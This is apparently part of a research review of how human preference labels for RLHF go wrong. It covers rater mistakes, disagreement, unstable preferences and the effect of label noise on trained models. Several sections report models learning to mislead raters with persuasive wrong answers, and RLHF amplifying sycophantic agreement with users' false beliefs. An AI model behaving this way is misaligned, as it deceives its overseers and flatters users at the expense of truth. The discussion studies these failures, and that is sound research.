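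Raters' overall impressions of a response affected their factual judgments too, even though they were asked about facts separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

Overall scores rose with length until responses started repeating themselves, and correlated strongly with how assertive a response sounded (0.68). Telling models to be assertive raised scores slightly, and telling them to be cautious produced the lowest scores of all, though the cautious models also refused far more requests. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because good answers tend to sound confident.

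### Agreement about critiques of code

Raters agree more when someone tells them what the error is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to write critiques of computer code, and asked raters to compare critiques of the same program, judging which was better. Raters often disagreed when the program came from low-rated responses in ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more on other programs, where a rater had inserted a subtle bug and written a description of it that appeared alongside the critiques.

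The inserted bugs were harder to find than bugs that raters had caught in ordinary labelling, so easier bugs can't explain the difference. They were also more severe, which may have made a critique that missed one look clearly worse. But the description probably explains much of the difference, because it gave both raters the same fact to look for, and a reliable one, since the person who described each bug had inserted it. Raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive or full of trivial complaints. Ties, which McAleese and colleagues broke at random, may also account for part of the low agreement on the other programs.

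Experienced programmers missed many of the inserted bugs when they had no description of them. These raters reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the short review time, then to gaps in knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

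They also looked at answers in ChatGPT's training data, most of them not about code, that one rater had called "flawless". A second rater working unaided gave 6% of such answers a substantially lower rating. The figure was 24% when the critic model had flagged a problem and the rater could read its critique. The difference doesn't measure how much the first raters missed, because the 24% covers only answers the model had picked out, and a persuasive critique can describe a problem that doesn't exist. But it does suggest that when two raters agreed an answer was flawless, they had sometimes both missed the same problem.

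### Raters who make the same mistakes

To find out how often raters are wrong together, researchers need tasks with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. In the other, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

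On the programs, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the verdicts had correlated with each other only because both tracked correctness, the correlation between raters would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation is far higher, so something besides correctness must have influenced both raters.

When raters cannot fully check a program, they probably judge it by a handful of easy tests. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the official set (0.59) than with whether it was correct. Most people who check programs this way will agree that a program works if it handles simple inputs, even if it fails on unusual ones.

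Wen and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, raters' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in one version of the training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and from 40.8% to 48.2% in another. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540).

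In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the training results mean. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

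This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for the finding about raters, because they accepted many persuasive wrong answers, however the models came to write them. The critics did not repeat the human study. It remains unclear how often raters would see such answers from a properly trained model.

### Experts with more time

More recent studies have used raters with more time, more expertise or both, but these raters still miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. Each student had published in the area, had proposed the research questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and students had to pass them to receive full pay.

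Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Of those claims, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly. False claims were much rarer in the rest of the material (27%), and people who expect most claims to be true will miss more false ones. But preference raters are in the same position when they read a good model's answers.

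Checking at this level is slow. According to Huang and colleagues, a single difficult claim can take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Experts spent over 400 hours across four rounds on the dataset's 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. A preference rater who spent that long on each claim might need several weeks for one pair of reports.

Raters do much better on short, well-defined checks. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), people and an automatic judge made the same 720 checks on long answers from web-searching agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). They disagreed on 35, and a developer who reviewed those found that the person was wrong in 27. The human error rate was therefore just under 4%, not counting any checks that both got wrong.

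Whole tasks are harder to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 agent runs that human raters had labelled successful in an earlier dataset and judged 8 to be failures, although some of these changes may reflect stricter guidelines. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors, but also 10% of the correct ratings.

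Asking raters how sure they are doesn't reliably separate good labels from bad ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the faults, and some misread evidence of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

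A second expert doesn't necessarily fix this either. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second raters whose specialty was even slightly different often deferred to the first rater or settled on the same superficial judgment, which raised agreement without making the labels more correct. Raters who work separately can also agree because they ran the same easy checks, as the correlations on Wen and colleagues' programs show. So the 71% agreement among GDPval's professionals, who spent over an hour on each comparison, doesn't show how often they were right. Huang and colleagues could measure accuracy only because they had planted claims whose answers they already knew.

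## How do ambiguity, taste and unstable preferences produce conflicting labels?

Two raters can check both responses carefully, find no error in either, and still choose differently. One may have understood the request in another way, or may prefer shorter answers. Such conflicting labels are called diverging preferences. They reflect different reasonable judgments, so more time or expertise won't necessarily make the raters agree. A rater may also have no settled preference between the two responses and could easily choose the other one next week.

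### Ten causes of a split vote

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. They converted those scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

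One study classed a pair of responses as diverging if its raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

The definition uses only the raters' votes, so it also counts disagreements caused by mistakes. Suppose all raters have the same tastes and each independently picks the better response 90% of the time. Four raters would still split on about 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three raters would split on 27%. Requiring a significant preference would remove some of these pairs, but mistakes by fairly reliable raters with the same preferences could still account for a large share of the 39% and 24%. HelpSteer2's figure may be lower partly because some of its pairs had only three raters.

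Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter count, which included only pairs where each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. They are harder to explain as raters wavering between two similar answers, although raters could also split this way if only some of them noticed an error.

To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages in each column below add up to about 160%.

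| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
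| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt can be fairly read in more than one way, so different responses can each be right. For example, when asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one model described itself as robust and scalable, while another printed a command line and waited for input.

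Disagreements over style were the most common. Raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. They also disagreed about how much physics an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should contain, and about which of two refried bean recipes written in the style of "Jabberwocky" was better.

In one example involving a refusal, the prompt asked for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government, and one response declined while the other engaged with the question. Refusals came up much more often in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The frequencies are therefore specific to these two sets of prompts and wouldn't carry over to, say, a dataset of coding questions.

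Disagreements about errors overlap with those in the previous section. In one pair of responses, the user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in number theory, and one response gave the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Some raters will miss a mistake like this, and others will notice it but think it matters less than the rest of the answer. Only disagreement caused by missing the mistake is clearly label noise, meaning labels that a rater would have changed with full information and attention.

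Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. The coding supports this less firmly than the percentages suggest, because the coders themselves disagreed fairly often about the causes. Three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counted a match only if two coders listed exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62.

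A bigger problem is that the ten causes don't include carelessness by raters. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a coder would still see one long answer and one short one, and would reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. But most pairs of responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees. A stronger test would have coders look for the same differences in unanimous pairs, without knowing how the raters had voted. If large differences in length were just as common there, length would not explain much of the disagreement.

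### Better responses leave more trade-offs

Many of these causes involve a trade-off. For example, a longer answer gives more detail but takes longer to read. Two raters who agree exactly on how accurate and how brief two responses are may still prefer different ones if one rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, while the other gives accuracy 0.4 and brevity 0.6.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total with accuracy at 0.8 | Total with accuracy at 0.4 |
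|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Response B | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

The first rater prefers A and the second prefers B. Neither has made a mistake, and rechecking the facts would not change either rater's mind. A and B have equal totals when accuracy has a weight of two thirds, so raters who give it more weight prefer A and those who give it less prefer B.

If B instead comes from a weaker model and scores 5 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, A is better on both criteria, so every rater prefers it regardless of how they weight the two. Many pairs look like this early in a model's development, because one response misreads the question or rambles. As training removes faults that make a response worse in every way, more of the remaining differences are trade-offs between criteria, so raters with different weights disagree more often.

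The taxonomy can't confirm this theoretical argument, because Zhang and colleagues coded each dataset once and didn't compare older models with newer ones. When raters disagree because the quality gap has shrunk, their preferences should be weak. They can disagree and still have strong preferences when the responses trade one virtue for another, as in the example, where A is ahead by 0.8 for the first rater and B is ahead by 1.6 for the second. The 11% and 15% of pairs with significant preferences on both sides look more like trade-offs, or missed errors, than like responses of similar quality.

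### Discretion when principles conflict

Raters rarely get instructions on how to weigh accuracy against brevity. For its HH-RLHF preference dataset, Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles.

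In one example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another also recommends a doctor, but adds that the doctor will quickly make the user feel better. A third tells the user to relax and get enough sleep. Which reply a rater prefers depends on how she ranks accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety, all of which are desirable in a medical answer.

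To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", which the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI, a public consultation on rules for a chatbot, had written as a starting point. The team had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair followed each principle better, with the option of choosing neither. Every pair then falls into one of three cases:

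- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in both the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Someone then has to decide which principle takes priority. A rater has even more freedom when no principle favours either response, because no principle can justify or rule out her choice.

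For the conflicts, the team estimated a priority *w* for each principle from how often the human label sided with it. They used the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of responses:

$$P(\text{label sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

In HH-RLHF, "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty" had the highest priorities, and "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" had some of the lowest, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle won all its conflicts. This could be because raters rank the principles differently, or because they all weigh how much is at stake in each pair. A rater who favors caution when the danger is serious and helpfulness when it is slight is not being inconsistent. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it treats all the human labels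 in a dataset as if they came from one person.

Human labels also went against the principles when there was no conflict, in 28.9% of consensus cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, and some surely are mistakes. But the consensus is GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and GPT-4o's own overall preferences went against it less than 1% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another capable model, the figures were 9.3% and 6.9%. A good part of the human figure could therefore reflect a different understanding of the principles, or a consideration missing from the list. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging one principle, such as "reject cruelty", takes some discretion.

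### Does the rater have a preference at all?

Survey research gives some reason to doubt that every rater has a view before being asked. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question again months later, because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Later work in psychology found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

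Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference labels. They divide raters' responses into four types and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies. The percentages below cover 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
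| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | An ordinary greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

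These examples make it hard to believe that every score expresses a stable preference. They don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases that were already inconsistent, and the 57% is a share of those 44 cases.

The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them. But a person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have been careless with the slider or reacting to an earlier part of the conversation, which the matching didn't cover. The researchers acknowledge that different states of mind can produce identical scores.

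### The similarity threshold and the 15-point cut-off

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to estimate how common inconsistency is. They used a program that scores how similar two prompts are, with 1 meaning identical, to find similar prompts rated by the same person. The similarity threshold was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

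In PRISM, the similarity score covered the prompts but not the replies. Of the 136 inconsistent comparisons, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical replies. The other 70 involved different replies to the same prompt, which a rater can have good reasons to score differently. A robustness check at the same threshold, on a much larger pool of 43,933 comparisons, gave a rate of 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which comparisons are included.

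Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* to study disagreement about harm. They had 100 people score each of 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). To create the prompts, they rewrote each of several thousand starting prompts at 11 levels of harm, then kept mostly borderline ones. Two versions of the same starting prompt can therefore have very similar wording but deserve different scores.

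Only seven pairs of prompts passed the 0.7 threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps about pupils. These four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 comparisons, so the 35.7% includes many raters who noticed a real difference.

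The remaining three pairs are a better test. Raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points were most common (24%) for two requests to run a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. On average, though, people scored the first request about 15 points higher than the second. The first mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second begins with a question about how to maximise power output. If raters tend to find the first more worrying, they may be responding sensibly to a difference that the single researcher who assessed the pairs considered irrelevant.

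The 15-point cut-off is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. But if those changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation however steady the raters were. In a check that used a similarity threshold of 0.6, raising the cut-off to twice each rater's own standard deviation reduced the inconsistent share from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

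A change of 15 points doesn't necessarily change a preference label either. A rater who scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first response. If the two responses had scored 62 and 60, a three-point change in one score could have reversed the label.

### Removing inconsistent raters

The best-known result in the paper is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from a different measure of inconsistency. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much one person's scores varied and divided this by the variation in random groups of that person's scores:

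$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the same size}}$$

The ratio can make raters who pay attention to what each prompt asks look less stable than those who react to its topic, because the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 20 to the question about recording grades and 80 to the one about pupils' personal details has more variation within the theme than someone who gives 80 to both, and a low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences.

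This would also help explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean score. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable raters are more permissive. It could equally mean that people who judge by topic give high scores to harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

The 18.6% figure is uncertain. In the simulation behind it, the team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful (a score above 50). Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, the 17 changes amount to 11.3% and all 28 changes to 18.7%. The published figure may therefore combine both sets of changes, in which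 case removing the less consistent half changed about one label in nine.

Even that effect is substantial, but most PluriHarms prompts are borderline, so a small change in the vote can flip the majority. Comparing the result with results from random halves of the raters would show how many labels flip just because the pool is different. The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change the labels, but not that the excluded people had no real preferences.

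Li and colleagues had used the same scores to argue that much of the disagreement reflects who the raters are. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These and other personal traits, considered separately, explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the model allowed traits to interact. Most of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. The rest of the disagreement could come from stable differences between raters that the questionnaires missed, or from raters wavering in their own judgments. With only one score per person per prompt, we can't tell which.

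### Asking the same people again

Showing people the same pair twice avoids the question of whether two prompts are similar enough. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, on responses from recent models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5). Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves. A model answered each question once with some of those facts and once without, and the participant said which answer they would rather receive.

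The questions were the raters' own, so they should have been well placed to know what they wanted. The researchers had also picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
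| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Raters failed to repeat their choice in about a third of cases, and in about a quarter even when they had called one response much better. These mismatches included answers of "about the same" the second time, as well as reversals. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties.

With 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because each person contributed several comparisons. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but a sample this small could produce a 15-point gap by chance. The researchers still used only the stronger preferences to test their reward model, which is a sensible precaution.

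### Self-consistency limits agreement

Unsteady raters also limit how well a group can agree. Suppose that on one pair, the first rater chooses response A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, and that every answer is an independent draw. The first rater repeats her own choice with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)², and the second with probability *q*² + (1−*q*)². The probability that they agree with each other works out as

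$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \frac{[p^2 + (1-p)^2] + [q^2 + (1-q)^2]}{2} - (p-q)^2$$

The fraction on the right is the average self-consistency of the two raters. Since (*p*−*q*)² can't be negative, agreement between them can't exceed that average. The two are equal only if both raters choose A at the same rate. The same limit holds when results are averaged over many pairs.

If the totals in the accuracy and brevity example are Bradley–Terry scores, the first rater chooses A 69% of the time and the second 17% of the time. Their average self-consistency is 64.6%, and subtracting (*p*−*q*)², which is 27.2 points, leaves an agreement rate of 37.4%. If they used the same weights, (*p*−*q*)² would be zero, but they would still sometimes disagree because each rater's choices vary.

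The limit depends on the answers being independent. If raters remember their first choice, measured self-consistency will be too high, and the real limit on agreement will be lower than it appears. If everyone's views change between the two sessions, perhaps because of new instructions, raters could agree with each other on a given day more often than with their earlier selves. The 68.0% isn't a general limit either, partly because of how the retest counted ties. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so if their answers were independent, they must have been at least that consistent with themselves.

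An agreement rate alone can't separate wavering from stable differences, as four imaginary groups of raters judging one pair show:

| Group | One rater matches herself | Two raters match each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone chooses A 90% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose B 90% of the time | 82% | 50% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 100% | 50% |

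Three of the four groups have an agreement rate of 50%. In the first, the labels contain no information about what anyone wants. In the last, they record a firm division of opinion, which could still come from two readings of the instructions rather than two sets of values. Telling these groups apart requires repeated judgments from the same raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack them. Without repeats, nobody can tell how much of MultiPref's 39% comes from raters who would have changed their minds.

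## What do inconsistent labels do to the trained model?

A preference dataset records a careless click, a shared misconception and a firm minority view in the same way, as one response preferred over another, but they affect the trained model differently. Random errors shrink the differences in quality that the model learns, but usually preserve the ranking of the responses. Errors that favour one kind of response, such as long or confident ones, change what the model learns to produce. When raters want different things, training combines their preferences by a voting rule that the developers probably did not choose.

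### Random flips shrink the learned gap

Suppose a share *p* of raters would choose response A over response B with full attention, and each label then flips at random with probability *e*. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches *p*′, the share of labels that favour A, so the reward model learns a reward gap of log(*p*′/(1−*p*′)). If the true gap is 2.0, 88% of raters prefer A. If 20% of their labels are then flipped at random, only 73% of labels favour A, and the learned gap is about 1.0.

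| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives *p*′ − ½ = (1−2*e*)(*p* − ½). As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the gap from one half shrinks but doesn't change sign, so the response that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels.

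Learned gaps can't grow past the values in the last row because wrong labels have more influence on training than right ones. Each label pushes the gap towards the labelled winner with a force of 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is that winner's current lead. If A already leads by 3, a correct label pushes the gap up with a force of 0.05, and a flipped one pushes it down with a force of 0.95. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this limit on one artificial pair whose correct label was always the same. The standard reward model's predicted preference settled near 80% with 20% of labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped, instead of approaching 100%.

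Smaller gaps between response scores can hurt the final model even if the responses are ranked correctly. Flipped labels also mean that a team needs more labels to tell a weak majority from chance. If a fraction *e* of labels is flipped and the vote is close, the team needs roughly 1/(1−2*e*)² times as many, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also matters more when gaps are small. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β). At β = 0.5, a gap of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a gap of 0.99 by about 7. A team could lower the penalty to compensate, but the model would then exploit the reward model's mistakes more.

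### How much noise costs in practice

To measure the effect of noise, researchers need labels they can treat as correct. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) took these from a large reward model trained on real preferences. A much smaller language model (770 million parameters) wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team grouped them into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the team corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training the smaller model on them with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

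They tried three types of noise:

- **Random:** every label has the same chance of flipping.
- **Stochastic:** the chance of a flip depends on the score gap, so close pairs flip most often.
- **Gaussian:** each response's score gets a random error, drawn from a bell curve, before the comparison.

The measure of success was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

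The label calculation roughly predicts this accelerating loss. Raising noise from 10% to 20% increases the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times the noise-free number, while raising noise from 35% to 45% increases the number needed from 11 to 100 times.

At the same noise rate, the three types of noise did similar harm. Labels with stochastic noise follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with every score divided by the same number, so the training loss's assumption about them was correct. The win rate still fell, which suggests that weak evidence and small gaps caused the harm. Strengthening the drift penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made the summaries worse.

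Gao and colleagues also estimate that 20–40% of the labels used in practice are noisy, which would put many datasets near the steep part of the curve. For human raters, they cite a range of 19–37% from MT-Bench. Those figures are exactly the disagreement rates implied by the 81% and 63% agreement rates between MT-Bench's expert raters. But a rater's error rate can be much lower than the disagreement rate. If two equally reliable raters err independently and disagree on 19% of pairs, each is wrong on only about 11%. The 37% also includes pairs where one rater chose a tie and the other chose a winner, and some of the remaining disagreements won't be errors.

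Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models, with GPT-5 as the judge. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, HH (Anthropic's helpfulness data) and TL;DR (Reddit summaries). They trained some models with DPO and used separately trained reward models to pick the best of 20 responses. The figures are win rates against the starting model.

| Model and dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
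|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
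| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

In all eight rows, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% hurt performance more than raising it from zero to 20%. The original labels also contained errors. If 20% of them were already wrong, the added flips would bring the total share of wrong labels to 32% and 44%.

The 43.9% win rate is surprising because picking a response at random should win about half the time. Shrunken gaps alone can't explain a rate below that. The reward model had probably learned accidental patterns from the flipped labels, and choosing its top-scoring response out of 20 favours whichever one most closely fits those patterns.

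Two other studies found that plain DPO copes badly with flipped labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every method it tested got worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair, and found that DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, lost performance fastest. Both teams, like Wang and colleagues, propose a replacement for standard training, so they have a reason to stress its weaknesses. But Gao and colleagues were not promoting a new loss, and their results point in the same direction. The models in the first two sets of flip experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the same noise would harm a much larger model.

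### Errors that follow length or confidence

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can teach a model different things. Suppose every pair contains a long response and a short one, the better response leads by 1 point, and the long response is better in half the pairs. In one dataset, 20% of labels flip at random. In the other, 40% of labels flip when the short response is better and none flip when the long one is better, which is also 20% overall. The table shows how much higher the reward model would score the long response than the short one.

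| Better response | No flips | Random flips | Flips only against short responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +1.00 | +0.57 | +1.00 |
| Short | −1.00 | −0.57 | −0.19 |

Random flips bring both numbers closer to zero. The one-sided flips give long responses an average bonus of about 0.4. If 60% of the labels were flipped on pairs where the short response was better, the reward model would score the long response higher every time, although only 30% of all labels would be wrong. Collecting more labels from the same raters would measure the bias more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

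The noise in Gao and colleagues' experiments didn't favour any particular kind of response. Their conclusion that the rate of noise matters more than its type therefore doesn't apply to errors like these, or to the preference for assertive wording that Hosking and colleagues found.

Optimization can then enlarge the bias. A well-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's belief even when that belief is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research that found raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. If the reward model learns to score every agreeing response *b* higher than every response that corrects the user, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(*b*/β). With *b* = 0.5, a model that initially agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time would agree 41% of the time after training at β = 1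 and 76% at β = 0.25.

Real responses vary in score within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that, in general, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with exp(*r*/β) among the starting model's responses, where *r* is the reward. Under weak optimization, the condition is that agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough, even if most score poorly. The effect is small when the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief.

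Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments, in which reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. Random label flips would shrink such a gap but would not create a preference for agreement where raters prefer correction.

### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

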